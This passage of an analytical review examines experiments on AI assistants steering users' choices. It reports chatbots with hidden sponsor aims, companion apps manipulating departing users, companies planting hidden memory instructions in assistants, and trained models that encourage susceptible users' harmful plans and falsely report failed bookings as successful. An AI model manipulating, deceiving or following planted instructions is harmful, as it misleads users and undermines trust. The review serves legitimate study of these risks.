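One group used a neutral chatbot instructed to act for the user's benefit. Another group's chatbot had a hidden aim, set by a scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user came to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. The last group's chatbot had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often people's preferences shifted and how many people, without being asked, mentioned signs of a hidden motive in their comments afterwards.

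| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Purchases: mentioned a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
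| Emotional problems: mentioned a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's summary gives different figures for harmful moves in purchases, 35.8% with the neutral chatbot and 62.3% with the hidden aim. The hidden aim added about 27 or 33 percentage points, depending on which pair is right. It added about 30 points for emotional problems. The groups whose chatbot had the hidden aim also missed out on the neutral chatbot's help, which moved about three in ten decisions to the good option.

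This is the most direct evidence that steering can harm people as well as influence them. But participants were choosing for an imaginary person and would not be affected by the result, which probably made them easier to influence. On the other hand, the researchers screened out people with mental or physical health conditions, who might have been more vulnerable.

### Steering shoppers

In Werner and colleagues' experiment, 528 people in the United Kingdom talked for up to ten minutes with a shopping assistant running on GPT-4 and then said which of two Haruki Murakami novels they would buy. The researchers told the assistant to favour *Norwegian Wood* for one group and *Kafka on the Shore* for the other, emphasising the favoured book's strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying. People were 36 percentage points more likely to choose a book when the assistant favoured it than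 when it favoured the other.

Werner and colleagues describe this as 36% of consumers who would switch if the steering changed direction. The figure compares people steered toward one book with people steered toward the other. There was no unsteered group, so the effect of steering in a single direction is unknown. If half of an unsteered group would have chosen each book, steering in one direction might have moved only about 18 people in 100. The instructions also told participants that the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, so they knew it might not act in their interest, but not which book it favoured. By the definition above, the experiment falls somewhere between open persuasion and manipulation.

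Salvi and colleagues tested something closer to a hidden sponsor. They recruited 2,012 people who regularly read e-books and let each choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, promising that they would receive it. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books shown to each person to be sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books at the top. The others talked to one of five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

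| What people used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Random choice would have given about 20%. Conversation alone made little difference, since the chatbot with neutral descriptions did only slightly better than the search page. The instruction to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ reliably in how well they carried it out.

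It is less clear that anyone was worse off. After choosing, people could keep the book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it in every group, with no reliable differences. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, this share fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. A simpler explanation is that nearly every book was good, since the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades. Being pushed towards one of them would then do a reader little harm. Promoting a poor product would be a harder test of whether the chatbots convince people.

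### Politically biased chatbots

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to discuss two political tasks with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the chatbot a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no bias, without telling participants. In one task, people formed opinions on little-known topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 and covenant marriage. In the other, they acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

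Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot moved an average of 5.7% of the budget out of education and 2.7% out of welfare, and gave 5.5% more to veterans and 3.0% more to public safety. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot moved 5.0% to education and 3.4% to welfare, mostly from public safety. Not all of these changes differed reliably from those made with the neutral chatbot, though the overall pattern was clear. Party loyalty therefore did little to protect participants from the chatbot's influence. They may have been open to advice because few people have firm views on how to divide a city's spare funds, and 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion.

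On the little-known topics, the conservative chatbot reduced support for liberal positions in both parties, while the liberal chatbot had no detectable effect. The supposedly neutral chatbot also moved people in a liberal direction, so the liberal one could add little. Even for an experiment, it is hard to build an unbiased assistant or a fair comparison group.

Fisher and colleagues had another model classify the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations, and found no reliable difference between the biased and neutral chatbots. The chatbots differed in subject matter. For example, the conservative one spoke more about security and safety. This resembles the case of the two savings accounts, in which each fact may be true and the assistant persuades by choosing which facts to mention. However, neither task had a correct answer, so the shifts show influence but not harm.

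### Whether tactics add anything

Sabour and colleagues found no sign that a chatbot with a manual of psychological tricks influenced people's decisions more than one with only a hidden aim. For purchases, the tricks were associated with more than twice as many mentions of a hidden motive, so they may even have been a disadvantage.

Two details weaken the comparison. The chatbot without the list of tactics still had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses before replying. Each group also had only about 39 people, who made three decisions each. The margin of error on the difference between the two steered groups is at least 12 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the tactics. For purchases, the tactics moved people's ratings of the options somewhat further, which may reflect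 such a benefit, but the reverse happened with emotional problems.

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, made a similar comparison with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. Some discussed the choice with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive. For others, the model had the same kind of goal but was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The rest read cards that argued for one side.

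In the policy conversations, the model used the techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing people's views on policy and their willingness to sign a petition. The instructions did help with investments, where they led more people to become surer of a view they already leaned towards, and with supplements, where they led more people to change sides. Overall, most of the effect in both studies came from the hidden aim alone.

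Heavy-handed tactics may put people off. Gemini tended to produce less change in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it disparaged other groups or raised doubts about the user's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear when it was already failing.

Salvi and colleagues found that a chatbot was less persuasive when it tried to conceal its persuasion. It raised sponsored choices by 14 points over a chatbot with neutral descriptions, compared with 34 for one that didn't try to conceal it, a reduction of more than half. The concealing chatbot wrote less about the sponsored books and said fewer discouraging things about the others.

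### Information and personalisation

The largest experiments on AI persuasion give little support to the idea, common in accounts of AI manipulation, that an assistant persuades people because it knows them well. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rate their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Most then talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models that argued for an assigned position, while control groups had no such conversation. A typical persuasive conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points.

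Personalisation added 0.43 points of persuasion. The researchers tried several methods, including giving the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training it on data that included age, gender and party, but none added as much as one point. Information had a larger effect. A model told to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective than the instruction just to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

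Giving people relevant evidence is rational persuasion, but the claims became less reliable as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. Instructing the more recent version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The errors themselves don't seem to have persuaded anyone. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more convincing. Making many claims appears to persuade people whether or not all the claims are true, perhaps because nobody can check them quickly enough. The most persuasive combinations of model and method produced about 22 claims per conversation, which would take about 45 minutes to check at two minutes each.

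Hackenburg and colleagues also showed how someone could build a persuasive chatbot cheaply. They trained one model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. A second model drafted at least twelve replies at every turn, and the software sent the one the first model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. The method doesn't require any information about the individual user.

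These findings count against explanations based on intimacy, but they don't refute them. A list of facts about a person is different from two years of conversations with her, and a nine-minute chat is too short for closeness to develop. Personal details may also matter more for purchases than for political opinions. Someone's age may do little to make a policy more attractive, but her plans for the spring matter a great deal to her choice of deposit. In Salvi and colleagues' data, conversations in which the chatbot tailored its praise of sponsored books to the reader were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the strongest predictors were the caveats and flat descriptions it gave the other books.

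### How many people notice

The experiments give very different answers about how often people notice steering, and much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers asked.

| Experiment | How people could report steering | Noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | General comments, no question about motives | 8–10% |
| Sabour and colleagues, purchases | General comments, no question about motives | 13–29% |
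| Salvi and colleagues, persuasion without labels | Question about bias or promotion | 22% |
| Salvi and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Question about bias or promotion | 15% |
| Fisher and colleagues | Question about whether the model was biased | 54% |
| Werner and colleagues | Question with a bonus for correct answers, after a warning about the seller | 61% |

Asking people about bias may make them suspect it, so the higher figures probably exaggerate how many noticed it during the conversation. Unprompted comments can undercount them, because people may notice something and not mention it. The rates are also hard to interpret without a rate of false alarms. Salvi and colleagues' results imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot described every book neutrally, so the persuasive chatbot raised suspicion by only about 12 percentage points. In Werner and colleagues' study,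 61% of participants detected the steering, although the paper's title describes it as "without detection".

Noticing the bias does not seem to protect people much. Fisher and colleagues found no reliable difference in influence between people who recognised it and people who didn't, though their groups were too small to rule one out. In Werner and colleagues' experiment, those who noticed were still more likely to choose the favoured book, though perhaps less so than the others. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, a warning and labels lowered sponsored choices by less than six points, which could be due to chance. Choosing the favoured option anyway is not necessarily irrational. A reader who knows that an assistant favours one novel has learned nothing good about the other, and she may like the sound of the favoured one. The argument therefore doesn't need its fourth premise, at least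 for choices like these. Suspicion would help the saver more, because she could look up the bank's terms.

### First conversations with unfamiliar chatbots

The argument's conclusion is about a trusted assistant, but almost all of these experiments took place in a single session with a chatbot that participants had never used before. Jones and colleagues point out that persuasion research generally has this limitation, and that it could bias the results in either direction. The experiments underestimate how much people's own assistants could influence them if trust grows with use, but overestimate it if people learn from experience when to doubt an assistant.

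The effects of one conversation can last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion remained. But they also doubt that many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for long without payment, which would limit its influence.

Averages can also hide how little most people's beliefs change. In Shen and colleagues' study, more than 1,000 people discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o. When the chatbot had a hidden aim that served someone else, the median change in belief was 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, although some people's beliefs changed far more, according to *Measuring Models’ Manipulation*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI. Software designed to detect manipulative language was almost useless for predicting whose beliefs would change. Guilt and flattery may fail to persuade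 a user who would be persuaded by a mild, well-chosen suggestion.

### Why rare steering escapes notice

In these experiments, the chatbot tried to steer people in every conversation. A sponsor who wanted to keep the saver's trust could let the assistant give honest advice nearly all the time. Suppose it steers 1 recommendation in 100, and she checks 1 in 20, chosen without regard to which are steered. The chance that any given recommendation is both steered and checked is

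1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000.

If she receives ten recommendations a day, she will check a steered one about once every 200 days. The chance that she has checked at least one steered recommendation after n recommendations is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 1,390 recommendations. By then, the assistant will have steered her about 14 times.

Even if a user checks a recommendation steered by the assistant's hidden aim, she may not recognise it as manipulation. If she checks 100 of 2,000 recommendations and the assistant makes honest errors in 5% of them, she will find about five honest errors alongside the one steered recommendation. She would then have good reason to treat the steered one as another mistake. If it contains only true facts, checking them will reveal nothing wrong unless she also looks for what the assistant left out.

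The calculation depends on her checking at random. If she checks every recommendation about where to put her money, and the assistant steers only those, she will examine every steered recommendation. But an assistant that remembers which subjects she never checks could steer only on those, and she would examine none of the steered recommendations.

Steering is more likely to be discovered when the assistant has many users. A million people with the same habits as the saver would check about 5,000 pieces of steered advice a day. Each piece would look like an isolated error to the person who checked it, and the pattern would become visible only if someone collected the cases and noticed that they all favoured the same bank.

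## Who can steer an assistant

A bank that wants an assistant to promote its deposits could offer its own assistant, built on another company's model. It could also pay the developer of a popular assistant, or plant text that the assistant will later read or remember. The developer could favour certain answers for its own reasons, or because a government orders it to.

| Party | Possible motive | What the user would see |
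|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Subscriptions, longer use, sales of its own products | A change in tone or advice, with no stated cause |
| Business that deploys the model in its own app | Sales, longer use | The business's name, but usually not its instructions to the model |
| Advertiser | Sales | A labelled advert, or nothing unusual if money affects the answer itself |
| Government | Control of information, support for its policies | Refusals on some topics, or a slant that is hard to detect |
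| Outsider who plants content | Sales, fraud, political influence | An ordinary recommendation, perhaps weeks later |

The steering experiments showed that chatbots with a hidden aim can change what people choose. A company that secretly gives an assistant instructions has tried to steer its users, whether or not it succeeded. To show that steering harmed users, researchers would have to compare what happened to them with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard outside a laboratory.

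### Developers and governments

A developer has the most control, because it trains the model, writes its standing instructions and decides what it can remember. It could misuse that control for profit. In a post about people who turn to its assistant Claude for emotional support, Anthropic says it wants to avoid AIs that "exploit users' emotions to increase engagement or revenue", whether because of their creators' business incentives or for other reasons. A developer can also quickly change the advice its users receive, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. The update made the model flatter users, which OpenAI said was unintended.

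A government can steer an assistant by setting rules for the company that runs it. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, for example, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Users can read a published rule and notice when an assistant refuses to discuss a topic. They would find it much harder to notice when an answer covers the topic but leaves out facts the government dislikes. Fisher and colleagues' experiment with politically biased chatbots suggests that such a slant could change people's opinions. But researchers built those chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show what any government has done.

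### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or adverts, so the companies that run them benefit when users stay longer, even when a user has said goodbye and wants to leave.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the companion would suffer, and some described physically holding the user back.

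In five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

The researchers' software sent these farewells, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells". In three collections of conversations between real users and chatbots, one of them from Flourish, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell. If users of the five apps said goodbye as often, they would get a manipulative reply in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

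These replies came from commercial products, but that doesn't show that the companies planned them. De Freitas and colleagues argue that the tactics are part of the apps' default behaviour, because they appeared after only a few messages. On three of the apps, however, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that users create its characters, so some clingy replies may come from how a user described the character. A company that profits from those replies still has little reason to remove them.

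De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. Participants then had to send a farewell and received, at random, either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
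| Polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper reports that manipulative replies increased engagement "by up to 14×". The largest increase was in the number of messages people sent after the companion hinted that it had more to say, and it is closer to 16 times based on the averages in the table. The ratio is so large because people who received a polite goodbye wrote almost nothing. The same reply increased the time people stayed about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

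Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many people kept writing out of politeness. In a later experiment, these tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, so a company that uses them may lose users in the long run.

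The experiment shows that such replies can prolong a conversation. It doesn't measure harm, except perhaps a minute of unwanted chat. The researchers told participants to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to continue. People who have used a companion for months might find its pleas harder to ignore, or easier because they have learned to.

### Adverts beside the answer

In early 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT for US users of the free version and the low-cost Go plan, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans*. By 21 October the programme covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI put its advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion on 31 August, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation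 System* (2026).

OpenAI says its rule is to label adverts, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence those answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. OpenAI also says advertisers receive totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see users' chats.

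OpenAI allows a conversation to influence which adverts appear, but doesn't allow adverts to influence the answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model interprets the chat and nominates suitable adverts, and an auction helps decide which one appears. The advertising service is separate from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in it doesn't delay the reply. If a saver asks about deposits and a bank's labelled advert appears under the answer, the bank is openly trying to persuade her, but it would be manipulating her if it had paid for a place in the answer itself.

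Separate software makes the promise easier to keep but can't guarantee it. If a developer found that users saw more adverts when they received longer, more open-ended answers, it could train the model to give such answers without any advertiser asking. OpenAI says it does not optimise adverts for the time people spend in ChatGPT, which would remove one reason to do this.

OpenAI at first excluded adverts from conversations about health and politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported that by August it allowed some health and finance adverts and had changed its rules four times since March. Reports differ on how it chooses adverts. In February, Business Standard reported that OpenAI used both the current topic and past chats. In August, Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that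 it used the current conversation but not past chats or memories. OpenAI may have changed its practice, or the two reports may describe different settings.

Outsiders have had few ways to check OpenAI's central promise that adverts don't affect ChatGPT's answers. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January, Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* noted that nobody had independently verified the company's claims, and that Altman had called adverts "a last resort" in 2024. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) has since examined who sees the adverts, which is a separate question from whether they affect answers. To test for that effect, researchers could ask the same shopping questions before and after a company starts advertising, and count how often the answers recommend it.

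Other developers had taken different positions by February 2026. Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for adverts in Gemini, which is a weaker commitment than a promise not to introduce them. A company without adverts can still favour its own products.

### Attempts to bias an assistant's memory

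An outsider who pays nobody can try to influence what an assistant remembers. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported in February that they had found about 50 distinct promotional attempts to do this over 60 days. The attempts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies hid instructions for the assistant behind ordinary-looking features that users might click. The instructions were to remember a company as a trusted source, and the most aggressive inserted whole passages of advertising copy.

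The companies were all real businesses, and one sold security products. They had the same motive as firms that try to climb search rankings. But a search page shows ten results, whereas the saver would see only her usual assistant recommending a bank. She might have clicked the button weeks earlier and forgotten it. The planted sentence would sit among facts she had given the assistant herself, and the assistant could treat it as one of her preferences.

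Microsoft counted attempts without measuring how many succeeded. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on an assistant's biased advice is invented. The count covers distinct examples found in email traffic, so it doesn't show how many people encountered them. Microsoft sells security software and runs its own assistant, so it has reasons to publicise the threat and to say its defences work.

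In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment, an assistant's memory did not make people more willing to take its advice. But a planted memory could still steer users without increasing their trust, by changing the advice they receive, which they would accept as readily as honest advice.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

A model can also learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn thumbs-up rather than thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. Most approved of sound advice, but a susceptible minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

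Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model learned the same behaviour without those hints.

A hypothetical example shows why training would produce this. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, and that 80% of ordinary users give a thumbs-up to sound advice and 10% to encouragement, compared with 30% and 90% of susceptible users.

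| What the model does | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 784 | 6 | 790 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Targeting susceptible users earns the most approval, so training pushes the model towards it. The gain is 12 ratings in 1,000, which a developer looking at average satisfaction would see as a slight improvement. A developer who read 50 conversations chosen at random would expect to find one harmful reply. In the experiment, the models trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

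Efforts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. In another setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking system failed. Because the user couldn't see the failure, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began discouraging people from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

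Researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, but a developer who searched it for an admission of hostile intent would usually have found none.

These experiments used simulated users in settings the researchers chose because they expected problems. The experiments show that training on user approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any assistant on the market behaves this way. OpenAI did use thumbs-up ratings to train the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, so the incentive exists outside the laboratory. However, OpenAI described that model as flattering users in general, not as singling out vulnerable ones.

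### Disempowerment in real conversations

Researchers from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group looked for signs of harm in actual use. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. If the saver asks Claude about the quarrel with her sister, Claude might confirm her unfounded suspicion that the sister is plotting against her, declare the sister toxic, or write a furious message that the saver sends unchanged.

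The study covered 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. One version of Claude filtered out conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for their potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The table gives the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

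| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For beliefs, a mild case could be failing to correct a mistaken statistic, and a severe one could be confirming a delusion about a government plot. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential, about 8%, compared with under 1% for software development. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot behaved as Claude did and had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

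The researchers also looked for signs that potential harm had become actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users ended relationships or confronted people as a result. In about 1 in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

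This is the closest any of the evidence on these parties comes to measuring harm in everyday use, but it lacks a comparison, so some of these people might have believed the same thing or sent an equally hurtful message without Claude. The count also excludes anyone who regretted a message but never told the assistant, and the researchers consider it a likely lower bound. Anthropic studied its own product, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis. Anthropic acknowledges that outside researchers must usually choose between AI companies' published analyses and public datasets that may not represent ordinary use. It has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data.

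These conversations also don't look like cases of a party steering a user towards a hidden aim. Anthropic says that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for verdicts and scripts and usually accept them with little objection. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way of distorting beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Users who treated Claude as an authority or felt attached to it more often showed signs of actually being affected. That fits the idea that trust makes people easier to mislead, although distress or loneliness could explain both the trust and the effects.

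Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs. They stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because these users didn't know they were mistaken. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how the raters would have rated a more careful reply.

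Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over that year. The researchers could not identify the cause. People may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

A developer that trained directly on these ratings would risk rewarding the behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced in simulation. Developers often use a preference model instead, a separate program trained to predict which replies people would judge better. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt Claude to take over the user's judgement. When they used it to choose among Claude's replies, the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially, which suggests that the model did not favour such replies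 as users appeared to, but did little to discourage them.

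## What protects users

Anthropic's preference model did little to discourage replies that replace a user's judgement, so users may need protections beyond an assistant's training. Designers can add explanations, pauses or expressions of doubt. Teachers can warn people about over-reliance, and governments can require oversight or ban manipulation.

A useful protection makes people reject more wrong advice without making them reject right advice. The saver's assistant is usually right, so if a warning made her reject answers at random, she would reject far more right answers than wrong ones.

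In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of cases correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. They adopted the model's correct advice in 64.3% of the cases they had first answered incorrectly, and resisted its wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases they had first answered correctly. A protection that made them more suspicious of all the model's advice could remove much of that 12-point gain.

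Protection against manipulation also has to work when the assistant or its owner is the manipulator. A bank that secretly arranges for an assistant to promote its deposit can also have it explain its advice well, sound suitably modest and leave out any warning.

### Explanations

An explanation can give the user something easier to check than the answer. If the assistant says it chose the deposit because it has no withdrawal penalty, the saver can look up that one fact instead of comparing forty accounts. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a right or wrong recommendation, and the paper also cites evidence that explanations can make people more willing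 to accept wrong ones.

Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason of the University of Southern California tested whether an assistant should explain itself differently to trusting and distrustful users. In *Adjust for Trust*, graduates answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

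Doctors' trust predicted whether they accepted a diagnosis. They accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive assistant gave a supporting explanation when a user's trust was below 5, and a counter-explanation (reasons its own answer might be wrong) when trust was above 8. Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance among distrustful users, and counter-explanations reduced over-reliance among trusting ones. Counter-explanations also lowered the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, so people weren't just rejecting more recommendations, right or wrong. Showing explanations every time helped less, and always showing supporting ones made the doctors less accurate.

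In another experiment, 60 people used a small language model, Llama 3.1, instead of the simulated AI. The table covers problems on which the person and the model initially gave different answers.

| User's trust | Outcome | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Rejected correct advice | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Accepted wrong advice | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high | Final answer correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

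These results meet the first requirement, at least in the laboratory. Outside the laboratory, few users report their trust or learn the right answer after every question, and Srinivasan and Thomason's attempts to infer trust from session records worked poorly.

The method offers no protection against a dishonest owner and could even help one. The owner could use the assistant's estimates of the saver's trust to make false recommendations when they are most likely to succeed. *Adjust for Trust* warns against this use and encourages developers to tell people when an assistant is modelling their trust. One of its own experiments used a small deception, displaying an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds although the AI was doing no extra reasoning. The message did not reduce under-reliance.

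### Expressed uncertainty

An assistant can also tell users which answers to doubt, though the effect depends partly on wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

Their own experiment tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers GPT-4o-mini had written in advance. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and open links. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw red shading on the individual words the model was least certain about.

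The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram did not, but both lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked less elsewhere. None of the three reliably improved accuracy. Perhaps people took the detail as a sign that someone had already examined the answer carefully.

Better estimates of uncertainty might have helped more. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used estimates like those current models produce, which are often too confident about wrong answers. Each display also used a different method to estimate uncertainty, so the amount of detail may not explain all the differences between them.

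A manipulator could make the assistant express confidence in the sponsor's deposit and doubt about every rival. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop did something similar when they added caveats to the books they were not promoting.

### Colour-coded warnings for physicians

Uncertainty signals may be more useful if they come from several models. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier found that planted errors lowered trained physicians' scores, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. They randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups. According to the trial's registration, participants had to be registered in Pakistan and have completed at least ten hours of training on ChatGPT or a similar model.

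Each physician assessed six written cases in about 75 minutes and could consult recommendations that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced in advance. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The control group saw only the recommendations. When physicians in the other group opened a recommendation, they also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for that case with a coloured light.

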